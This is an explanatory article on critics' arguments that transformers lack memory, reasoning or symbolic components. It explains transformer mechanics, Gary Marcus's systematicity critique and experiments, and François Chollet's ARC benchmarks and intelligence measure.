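# Do transformers need fundamental additions? The critics' case on memory, reasoning and common sense

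## What is a transformer, and what do its critics say is missing?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the sequence can use information from earlier positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with one stack for the source sentence and another for the translation. Today's language models generally keep only the second stack, and nearly every leading AI system uses some version of the design.

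The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the AI researcher François Chollet and the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun have argued for years that the transformer design lacks parts that intelligence needs, though they disagree about which parts. Seeing how the network processes a single piece of text makes their arguments easier to understand.

### One token, from input to output

After the text "The keys are in the blue drawer. She opened the blue", the next word should be "drawer". A small program first cuts the text into tokens, which are often pieces of a word, such as "ing" or "pre", and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI's technical report on two large Chinese models that anyone can download, describes a list of about 128,000 entries. The modern figures below are for the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

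The last token, the second "blue", has a number that identifies one column of a large table. That column is the token's embedding, a vector of 7,168 numbers in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 512 in the 2017 model. The original design adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Phuong and Hutter explain in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) that without some such signal, the network would treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

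The vector then enters the first layer, which begins with attention. The layer multiplies the vector for "blue" by one matrix to get a query, q. It multiplies the vector at every position so far, including this one, by two other matrices to get a key, k, and a value, v. Then it compares the query with each key, and the weight on position t comes out as

αₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ/√d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If there are three positions and their scores (the q·k/√d part) are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the best match dominates the mix without shutting out the rest. Later positions get a weight of zero. Each layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel with separate matrices, 8 in the 2017 model and 128 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and adds the combined result to the vector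 it started with.

One way a network can find "drawer" is by using two layers. In an early layer, the position holding "drawer" stores information about the token just before it, the first "blue". In a later layer, the second "blue" produces a query that matches this information, and attention copies the value from "drawer". The copying must happen in a later layer because it depends on the information stored in the earlier one.

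The feed-forward network comes after attention and works on each position by itself. In the 2017 model, it expands the vector to 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. DeepSeek-V4-Pro splits this part into 384 smaller networks called experts, and each token goes through six of them plus one that all tokens share. The model therefore uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights, the numbers learned in training, to process each token.

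DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 such layers, while the 2017 model had six in each stack. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the list, and the same exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. The process then repeats with "drawer" as the newest token.

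The chosen token is the only route from the top of the stack back to the bottom, and one choice out of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. A new position can also draw on what earlier positions computed, because the software stores their keys and values, but only at the same level of the stack. Layer 10 can use what earlier positions brought into layer 10, but not what they worked out in layer 50.

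### What the design fixes in advance

Every token gets the same number of layers, whether it completes "blue drawer" or a long multiplication. A longer text gives attention more positions to compare, which increases the total work but not the number of steps that can build on one another. In *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat this fixed depth as one of the main theoretical limits on the design. The newest models still have a fixed depth. The six in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open-source family from November, range from 28 to 64 layers.

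A transformer can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, usually called chain of thought. If a model produces 1,000 tokens of working before its answer, the stack runs 1,000 times, and each run can use the tokens from the runs before it. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that makes 61,000 layers one after another. Yuan and colleagues cite a proof that T steps of chain of thought let a constant-depth transformer simulate any Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates) of size T.

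The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Phuong and Hutter give one algorithm for training, which changes the weights, and a separate one for use. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction can shape the rest of that conversation because it is part of the input text. A new conversation starts from the same weights, without the correction.

So anything new has to fit in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's window holds a million tokens, roughly the length of several long novels. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token unless it is put back by the harness, the ordinary software that feeds the model input, runs its tools and keeps its notes. In ordinary chat, DeepSeek's software deliberately discards the model's earlier reasoning each time the user sends a new message, but it keeps all of that reasoning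 when the model is working with tools.

### Where the weights come from

Most of the training is pretraining, which uses next-token prediction on a huge body of text. At each position the network produces its probabilities, and the training program computes a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability on the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Gradient descent then shifts all the weights, θ, a small step η in the direction that lowers the penalty:

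θ ← θ − η∇loss(θ)

DeepSeek-V4-Pro went through 33 trillion tokens of this, including web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and works on whole answers. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes those that score above their average more likely. This suits mathematics and programming, where a rule or a test can check the result. For tasks with no such check, DeepSeek has the model grade attempts against a written rubric. A language model trained this way to work through a long chain of thought is called a reasoning model.

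### Four kinds of change

When a transformer keeps failing at a task, its developers can scale it up, train it differently, change the network itself, or add a component outside it.

Comparing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with DeepSeek-V4-Flash isolates the effect of model size fairly well, because the two share most of their design and trained on nearly the same amount of text. Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and Flash has 284 billion. Before any reinforcement learning, Pro scored 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, and Flash scored 30.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, Pro scored 87.5% and Flash 86.9%. The extra weights improved factual recall a lot but barely changed the reasoning score, although both reasoning scores were so high that the test may have had little room to show a difference.

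Reinforcement learning on chains of thought is an obvious example of a change in training, since it adjusts the model's weights but leaves its layers and their connections alone. DeepSeek offers three levels of reasoning effort in a single model, partly by penalising length differently for each level during this stage.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an example of a change inside the network. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that only 24 of its 93 layers keep a full index of the text for attention to search. The other 69 fold each new token into a running state of fixed size. This saves memory on long texts, but the state cannot hold every detail as the text grows. There is no agreed point at which a modified transformer becomes something else. DeepSeek also altered attention heavily, merging stored entries in groups of 4 or of 128, and still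 describes its models as retaining the transformer architecture.

Outside components include calculators, search engines, files for notes and the harness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar puzzle environments, and 99% with a new harness. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published both scores, and Marcus (2026) reproduces them in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*.

Hardly anyone would call more scale a fundamental addition. People disagree about outside components because they are judging different things. Someone judging the whole system can say that the critics were right and the industry has quietly taken their advice, while someone looking only at the network can reply that nothing basic about it had to change. The boundaries between these categories are also unclear. While solving the puzzles, Astra wrote compact symbolic notes on the state of each environment,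 and Marcus, who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this extraordinarily vindicating. But a trained neural network wrote those notes, and as Marcus himself complains, outsiders know little about how the system works.

### The critics, and how much they claim

Marcus stresses an explicit world model, a persistent, updatable record of things and their states that a program can consult. He told the American radio programme Marketplace (2025) that people should program some of the world's rules in directly. Chollet stresses the ability to cope with problems unlike those in the training data, which he thinks requires program synthesis, a search for a program that reproduces given examples. LeCun left Meta to build an alternative at his startup AMI, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He stresses a learned world model, a trained network that predicts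 how a situation will change, including after an action. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, stresses continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge or skill from use after the main training has ended.

Marcus and LeCun mean different things by "world model", which causes much confusion. In his 2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus says he is not clear how LeCun defines the term. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by 蒋 (2026) in the Chinese feature *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, thinks it has become a label for whatever current AI lacks.

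The critics' claim also comes in three strengths, and a result can refute one without refuting the others. The strongest version is that transformers cannot do certain things at all. Yuan and colleagues collect proofs that a transformer with fixed depth and finite precision, answering in a single pass, can compute only what certain shallow circuits can. Those conditions matter, because the same survey describes how chain of thought relaxes the limit. LeCun made an equally absolute claim in a November 2026 interview. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he said that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. As worded, that claim is about training data, so it would not cover a transformer that also learned from video.

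A more modest version of the claim is that transformers cannot do a given task reliably without an added part. In Marcus's 2025 essay, ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. He concluded that it could approximate chess but not play it reliably. A single game can't establish or refute such a claim. Better evidence would be the error rates of current models with and without the added part. Marcus's examples come from models that are now more than a year old.

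In the remaining version, critics grant that transformers can do the task but object to how much computation or training data they need. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a puzzle solver without a neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3, for $0.000035 a task. They estimate that this is over 5,000 times cheaper than the top contest entries of 2025, which had similar scores. The comparison is loose because those entries were scored on a private set of tasks, and 13% is a low score. When Case and Danger combined their solver with the previous year's winning neural entry, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They object to using neural networks for the part of the work that a short symbolic search can do more cheaply,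 but they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

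## Why does Gary Marcus think neural networks need symbols?

Marcus's case against neural networks is older than the transformer. It grew out of a dispute in cognitive science about how people think, and he later applied it to AI.

### Systematicity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, an attack on connectionism, the view that the mind works like a neural network. They argued from the fact that anyone who knows how to say in English that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. They called this systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences brings with it the ability to understand certain others. A person who had memorised an enormous phrase book would lack it, and might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing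 how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that sentences have parts. "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and English allows a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase in that order, so anyone who knows the pattern can understand both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Thoughts are systematic in the same way. They concluded that thoughts must also consist of reusable parts, or symbols, and that the mind must process thoughts according to how their parts fit together.

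They didn't think the networks of the time could do this. A network might represent "John loves Mary" by switching on three features: John as the one acting, loving, and Mary as the one acted on. To add "and Bill hates Sally", it would switch on three more. But the same six features would also represent John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary, so the information about who goes with whom is lost. A separate feature for every combination would fix this, but the network would then need nearly as many features as there are sentences. The missing ability is variable binding, which means attaching a particular value (Mary) to a role (the person John loves) for as long as the thought lasts.

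Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could get its structure by imitating an ordinary computer. In that case, they said, the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma: a network that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing symbols is not an alternative to them. The second half of the dilemma matters much less in engineering, where a network that learned to handle symbols on its own would be a success.

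### The network that could not copy odd numbers

Marcus made the objection testable. In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998), he argued that the popular networks of the time could not extend a universal rule to items outside the range of their training examples. He gave a fuller account in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. A rule such as "add -ing to the verb" applies to a variable and works for any value of that variable. People easily apply it to verbs they have never encountered, including "outgorbachev".

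He also had evidence from infants. He and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" with one pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and then played them sentences made entirely of new syllables. The infants paid attention for longer when a new sentence broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than when it followed it ("wo fe wo"). Because the syllables were new, the infants couldn't have told the two kinds of sentence apart by remembering particular syllables.

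For the network, Marcus chose about the simplest rule there is, copying. The network had four input nodes, one for each digit of a binary number, four output nodes, and a hidden layer in between. It trained on pairs like these:

| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

All of these numbers are even, so their last binary digit is always 0. People say the output for 1111 should be 1111, but the network generally produced 1110.

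The cause lies in backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much to change each connection. In simplified form, the change in a connection's weight is

Δw = η · δ · x

where η is the step size, x is the activity of the node the connection leaves, and δ is an error signal at the node it enters. The input node for the last digit is 0 in every training example. For the connections leaving it, x is therefore always 0 and so is Δw, and they keep the random values they started with.

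The output node for the last digit has a different problem. In training, its correct answer is always 0. If it starts out producing 0.5, the error lowers its incoming weights until it produces roughly 0 for everything the hidden layer sends it. The other three output nodes learn to copy, but their errors don't affect the updates to the connections that enter the fourth. Marcus considered whether the hidden layer they share could help, but it doesn't, because each output node still has to learn its own connections from that layer. When 1111 arrives, the last input node becomes active for the first time, and its signal travels through untrained connections towards an output node that has learned to produce 0.

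In the training data, the probability of a final 1 is exactly zero. Marcus accepts that the network's inference is mathematically sound, but people draw a different one.

Training the last node more didn't help either. Marcus built a second network with an extra input that set whether to copy a number or invert it, swapping its 1s and 0s. He trained it to invert all 16 possible numbers, so every node got plenty of use, but to copy only the even ones. It still could not copy 1111. A network with one node per word had the same trouble with sentences. After training on "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", it could not finish "a blicket is a".

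Marcus accepted that neural networks can represent rules. A network that holds a whole number in a single node, connected to the output with a weight of 1, will copy any number. But a network that simple can't learn arbitrary pairings, such as names with telephone numbers. He wanted a system that could do five things: keep variables distinct from their values, represent relations between variables, bind a value to a variable, apply an operation to any value, and learn such relations from examples. Ordinary computers do the first four by design. For example, a computer copies a number by copying every bit in parallel, so it can copy numbers it has never processed before.

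### SCAN

Twenty years later, networks could translate between languages, and *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested whether they had also become systematic. It introduced SCAN, a small artificial language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each of which translates into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

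They tested recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. They compared 180 configurations, half of them with an early form of attention, and none was a transformer. The results depended almost entirely on how they divided the commands between training and testing:

| Trained on | Tested on | Best network overall | Best network for this test |
|---|---|---|---|
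| A random 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Commands needing up to 22 actions | Commands needing 24 to 48 | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, plus all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, plus all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 0.08% | 1.2% |

The random test shows that these networks were doing much more than memorising, since the best one reached about 93% accuracy after seeing only 4% of the commands. But unlike a person, they couldn't work out "jump twice" from knowing "run", "run twice" and "jump".

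The network did well on "turn left" because the same action appears in other commands, such as "walk left", which also begins with a left turn. It saw the jumping action only after the single word "jump". Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal vectors for different commands and found that "run" was close to "look" and "walk", while "jump" was not close to any other command. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) also links the failure to this isolation, since a network that generalises by similarity needs similar commands to generalise from. When Lake and Baroni added 8 longer "jump" commands to the training set, which someone who had grasped the rule would not have needed, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

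Even the successes looked odd. One network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly and got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

Later recurrent networks did a little better on the "jump" test. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports a score of 12.5% and accepts that the networks generalise in the fuzzy, similarity-based way that Fodor and Marcus had conjectured. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that SCAN does not always measure the generalisation it was designed to test. They reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on this version. A high SCAN score is therefore weaker evidence for systematicity than it looks.

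### Training a transformer to be systematic

Six years later, the same two researchers got an ordinary transformer to pass most of these tests by changing how it was trained (Lake and Baroni, 2023, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*). The model was tiny by current standards, with about 1.4 million weights.

Their network trained on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar, rather than on the usual single task in which each word keeps its meaning. In one task "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" might mean "do it three times", while in another they meant something else. Each input held some worked examples and a new instruction to carry out. Memorising meanings didn't help because they kept changing, so the network could do well only by working them out from the examples and combining them. Training a network to learn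 from examples it receives while in use is called meta-learning. The weights stayed frozen during testing.

Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of puzzle to 25 people, with 14 worked examples and 10 new instructions. The people gave the answer that fully followed the rules 80.7% of the time, and the transformer did so 82.4% of the time. The researchers had deliberately mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the human rate, which makes the match less impressive. When they took the model's most probable answer each time, the model from the best training run made no mistakes.

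For SCAN they used a simpler version of the method that shuffled word meanings during training. The transformer scored 99.78% on the "jump" test, compared with 0.73% for a transformer of the same design trained normally. On two tests of unfamiliar combinations, it scored 99.96% on "around right" and 99.94% on "opposite right", while the normally trained transformer scored 48.87% and 0%.

Those last three figures are a problem for the view that attention had already answered Marcus. The ordinary transformer, which has attention, scored 100% on the random test but failed with "jump" about as badly as the recurrent networks had. The figures are also a problem for Marcus, because the fix involved no symbolic component.

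The meta-trained transformer still got every one of the longer SCAN sequences wrong, and it scored zero on three kinds of unfamiliar sentence structure in a second benchmark, COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works on new test items when the task resembles the training tasks, but fails beyond that range. They also report preliminary experiments suggesting that systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for GPT-4, but that model is now more than three years old.

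### How attention can bind

The main reply to Marcus is that attention lets a network copy and bind symbols it has never seen together. The "blue drawer" example in the previous section used this mechanism, which researchers who study the insides of language models call an induction head. A head is one of the parallel attention comparisons within a layer.

Suppose a text contains "zorb blicket" and, some way further on, "zorb" again. For simplicity, treat each made-up word as one token. As with "drawer", the position holding "blicket" carries a record of the token before it, and the induction head compares the newest token with such records. If **x** is the vector for the newest token and **p**ₜ is the record stored at position t, the score is

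**x**ᵀ M **p**ₜ

where M combines the query and key matrices. If training has made M close to a multiple of the identity matrix (the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged), the score measures how similar the two vectors are. It comes out highest where the stored token is the same as the newest one, here at "blicket", so that is the word the head copies.

Nothing in M refers to "zorb" or "blicket", so the same numbers would match and copy any other pair, including pairs that never occurred in the training data. In Marcus's terms, the record of the preceding token acts as the variable and the copied token as its value. A transformer also avoids the earlier problem with John, Mary, Bill and Sally. Every word has its own position, so the transformer doesn't have to represent a sentence as a single set of active features, and the position for "loves" can collect information about who loves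 whom.

The binding is a matter of degree, though, because the wrong positions always get some share of the attention. If the right position scores 10 and 50 others score 0, the right one gets a weight of 0.998. With 100,000 others, the weight drops to 0.18. A model can compensate by learning a larger gap between the scores, and a score of 20 for the right position would raise its weight to 0.9998. But the model has to learn this, while a program that looks up a variable gets the right value however much else is in memory.

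### The 2020 programme

Marcus set out what he would build instead in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He proposed four steps:

1. **Hybrid architectures.** These are neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to rules, code or logic operating on symbols. One of his examples was the Go program AlphaGo, in which neural networks judge positions and a symbolic search explores the possible moves.
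2. **Large stores of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal.** Some of this would be built in from the start, especially basic frameworks for time, space and causality. Marcus and two colleagues had written general axioms about containers, from which a program might work out that water in a kettle with its lid on can only leave by the spout.
3. **Tools for reasoning over that knowledge.** He pointed to CYC, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic. It could draw subtle conclusions about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the story into logic by hand.
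4. **Cognitive models.** These are Marcus's explicit world models, which the system would have to build for itself from text or video.

Each step depends on the ones before it, and Marcus said that hybrids were necessary but not sufficient. Much of his evidence came from GPT-2, a transformer released in 2019. When prompted with a story in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Language models stopped making such simple mistakes long ago, so the example no longer supports his programme. Marcus still thinks that events have supported him. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he cites the coding tool Claude Code as proof that the first step has happened, and he expects the other three to follow.

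Marcus's most recent academic statement is more measured than his 2020 prediction that robust AI would *necessarily* combine learning with symbol manipulation. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) still reject the idea that scaling is enough and say that large models still have problems with reliable symbolic reasoning. But they call neurosymbolic methods only the most promising path, particularly where an application needs structured knowledge, explanations or trustworthiness. This claim is easier to defend, and it leaves open the possibility that a transformer could achieve robust AI by another route.

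### How much of the 1998 argument applies to transformers

Marcus used the copying network again in 2020 to show why the first step was needed, although GPT-2 already existed. The explanation for that network's failure does not apply to transformers, because it depends on each digit having its own connections, so that the network learns nothing about one digit from practice with another. A transformer uses the same matrices at every position, so if each digit is a token, a 1 in the last place goes through the same weights as a 1 in the first. A made-up word like "blicket" no longer poses the same kind of problem either, because the model reads and writes it as a string of familiar pieces.

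That removes the proof of failure but doesn't guarantee success. A transformer trained from scratch on only Marcus's even numbers could still learn that the last digit is always 0, because it receives each token's position and every example fits that rule. The 0.73% result on the "jump" test shows that this kind of failure does happen.

A chatbot's weights, by contrast, don't change when someone types in Marcus's four pairs and asks about 1111, so backpropagation can't cause an error at that point. The model has to recognise a pattern in its context window, and its pretraining data already included a great deal of copying and many texts that introduce a new name and then use it. In that respect, pretraining is more like Lake and Baroni's 100,000 tasks than Marcus's four pairs.

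Marcus can answer that this only enlarges the training range, without helping a network get beyond it. He told Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that current models still break down when a problem is far enough from their training data. The score of zero on longer SCAN sequences fits that view. But the view is hard to test on a commercial model, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data, and a model with a wide enough range may seldom meet a problem outside it.

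In 2020 Marcus wrote that if a successful neural network turned out to contain parts that map onto symbol manipulation, it would be a victory for both symbols and neural networks. Induction heads come fairly close to such a mapping. By that generous standard, Marcus was largely right that intelligence needs something like variables. But if ordinary training can produce this machinery, the 1998 argument gives no reason to add it by hand. The case for adding it then depends on how often the learned version makes mistakes that a program would not.

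## What did François Chollet's tests set out to show, and what happened to them?

François Chollet tried to avoid the problem of unknown training data by making up puzzles that nobody had published, so no model could have memorised the answers. He began the work at Google. Since 2024 ARC Prize, a foundation he started with Mike Knoop, has run the tests, which are now in their third generation. GPT-3 scored zero on the first, and the best models of November 2026 get nearly everything right on all three.

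### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to researchers measuring progress in AI by skill at particular tasks. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that the person is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it with a general ability that would also work on other things. The inference fails for a chess program, because its developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice games. Chollet therefore treats skill as a product of intelligence, and defines intelligence itself as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

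intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Skill is how well the system performs once it has learned the task. The full formula also weights each task by how much we value it and gives less credit to a system that only sometimes reaches the required level.

The other three terms use algorithmic complexity, written H, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. Generalisation difficulty describes how different the test is from the practice:

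generalisation difficulty = H(solution | practice solution, initial system) / H(solution)

The bar means "given". The top line is how much more program the system would need to pass the test, given the shortest program that performs perfectly during practice and whatever the system had at the start. If the practice program already passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the task earns the system no credit.

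Priors are the share of the solution that the system had before it met the task:

priors = 1 − H(solution | initial system) / H(solution)

Only relevant information counts here, so knowing the capital of Peru barely counts against a system when the task is a grid puzzle. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while it learns. Each repetition of a lesson counts, so a slow learner that needs many repetitions uses more experience than a fast learner that needs only one.

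Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both begin with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs experience of 0.9, so it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. By this measure, the first is twice as intelligent as the second, even though they are equally skilled.

No general method can compute H, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system. Chollet meant it as a guide for designing tests and said that other definitions might be just as valid. He left out computing time and energy but listed them as possible additions. For a language model, the important term is priors. If a model has trained on a million similar puzzles, a high score on the next one is weak evidence of intelligence in this sense.

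### A small puzzle

Chollet tried to put the definition into practice with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. He kept 200 of its 1,000 puzzles private. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, and the solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing output grid exactly. The puzzles avoid words, arrows and anything else that people learn from their culture. They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects hold together when they move, a sense of small numbers and some basic geometry.

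One of Chollet's puzzles has a red object that moves until it touches a blue one. Here is a miniature version, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty squares:

```
Example 1    R . . . B      becomes    . . . R B
Example 2    B . R . .      becomes    B R . . .
Test         B . . . R R    becomes    ?
```

"Move red three squares to the right" fits the first example but not the second. "Erase the red and put one red square next to the blue one" fits both, and gives `B R . . . .` for the test. "Slide the red object towards the blue one until they touch" also fits both but gives `B R R . . .`.

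Most people would choose sliding, because they see the two red squares as one object and expect it to keep its shape. The examples fit either rule, since both have only a single red square. This is why Chollet wanted to spell out the core knowledge a solver needs. It is also a case of generalisation difficulty, because a rule that fits the examples perfectly can fail on the test.

### Fetching a program and writing a new one

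The answer to such a puzzle is in effect a short program, such as "while red is not touching blue, move red one square towards blue". In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of such programs, absorbed from human writing. When prompted, the model fetches one and applies it. He calls this "memorize, fetch, apply", and accepts that with suitable training data a model working this way can reach any level of skill at any task.

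Chollet thought language models couldn't cope with novelty. A model might have one stored program for moving an object and another for detecting contact, but still lack the combination that a new puzzle requires. Combining stored programs into a new one is called program synthesis. He thought language models already had more than enough programs but couldn't recombine them while in use. A bigger model trained on more text would store more programs, but each ARC puzzle requires one that the model hasn't stored. So he expected scaling to improve performance on familiar tasks and to do very little for ARC.

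His 2019 paper sketched a different kind of solver. People would first write a small programming language of basic grid operations. The solver would generate candidate programs in that language, keep those that reproduce the examples, rank them by simplicity or likelihood, and submit the best three. The search grows quickly with program length. With 50 operations, there are 6.25 million possible sequences of four and about 39 trillion of eight. The solver therefore needs something like intuition to decide where to look, which Chollet would get from a neural network. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes the version he is pursuing at his lab, Ndea, in which the system adds useful abstractions to a library as it solves problems and reuses them later.

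### ARC-AGI-1: five years, then o3

The results supported him for a long time. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger effort, had reached only 5% by 2024. A crude form of program synthesis did better. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper on its newest test, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search over hand-written operations.

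Neural networks took the lead in the 2024 contest, where the best score was 53.5%. That score relied on test-time training, which briefly adjusts a network's weights using the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. Weights normally stay fixed while a network is in use.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had not published. It made six attempts at each puzzle, which cost about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts at each, it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize could not say how much that had helped.

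Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and said o3 had fixed the weakness he had been describing. He speculated, since OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, that the model searches through possible chains of thought, each of which is a program in ordinary language. If so, o3 was doing program synthesis guided by a neural network, much as he had recommended. He also pointed out that nobody can run such a program to see whether it gives the right grid. Another model has to evaluate it, and may do so badly on unfamiliar problems.

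He concluded that "architecture is everything", but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The reasoning model o3 was trained differently from GPT-4o, and the result doesn't show that it needed a different architecture.

Chollet's narrower claim, that pretraining on more text would not be enough, has held up much better. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 when they had to answer without a reasoning stage. In the conference talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". The rapid progress of reasoning models is compatible with that claim.

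### ARC-AGI-2 and the problem of practice

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same kind of grids but puzzles that required longer chains of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. Chollet had guessed beforehand that o3 might score under 30%. The best entry in that year's contest, from a team at NVIDIA, scored 24% with a small model of four billion weights, and nobody won the prize for reaching 85%.

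Commercial models, which don't have to run on the contest's limited hardware, soon passed that mark. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026, GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

ARC Prize doubts that these scores mean what they would have meant in 2019. While ARC Prize was checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the right colours for those numbers in ARC puzzles, but the prompt contained only the numbers and never mentioned ARC. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data.

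A model could pick up the colour code from public puzzles and from solvers posted online, so knowing the code doesn't prove that it has seen the answers to private puzzles. The makers have a subtler worry, which is that a lab can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, a private puzzle will closely resemble something from training, and the model will hardly have to adapt. The makers believe that this has happened, by accident or on purpose. In Chollet's formula, that would mean the labs raised skill by raising priors. But the colour code is the only direct evidence the makers give, and it can't show how much of the improvement came this way.

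### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Chollet had complained in 2019 that his own format was too closed. He would have preferred a test in which the solver could try a hypothesis, see what happened and try again. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, works like that.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click on any square. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics.

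ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game, and kept only those that at least two people finished. Its slogan that humans score 100% therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes all of them.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level, the human baseline h is roughly the median count among the people who completed that level. If a model takes a actions, it scores

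level score = (h/a)²

so a model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. The rules cap the bonus for beating the human count, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate. Later levels carry more weight: in a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Suppose a model matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

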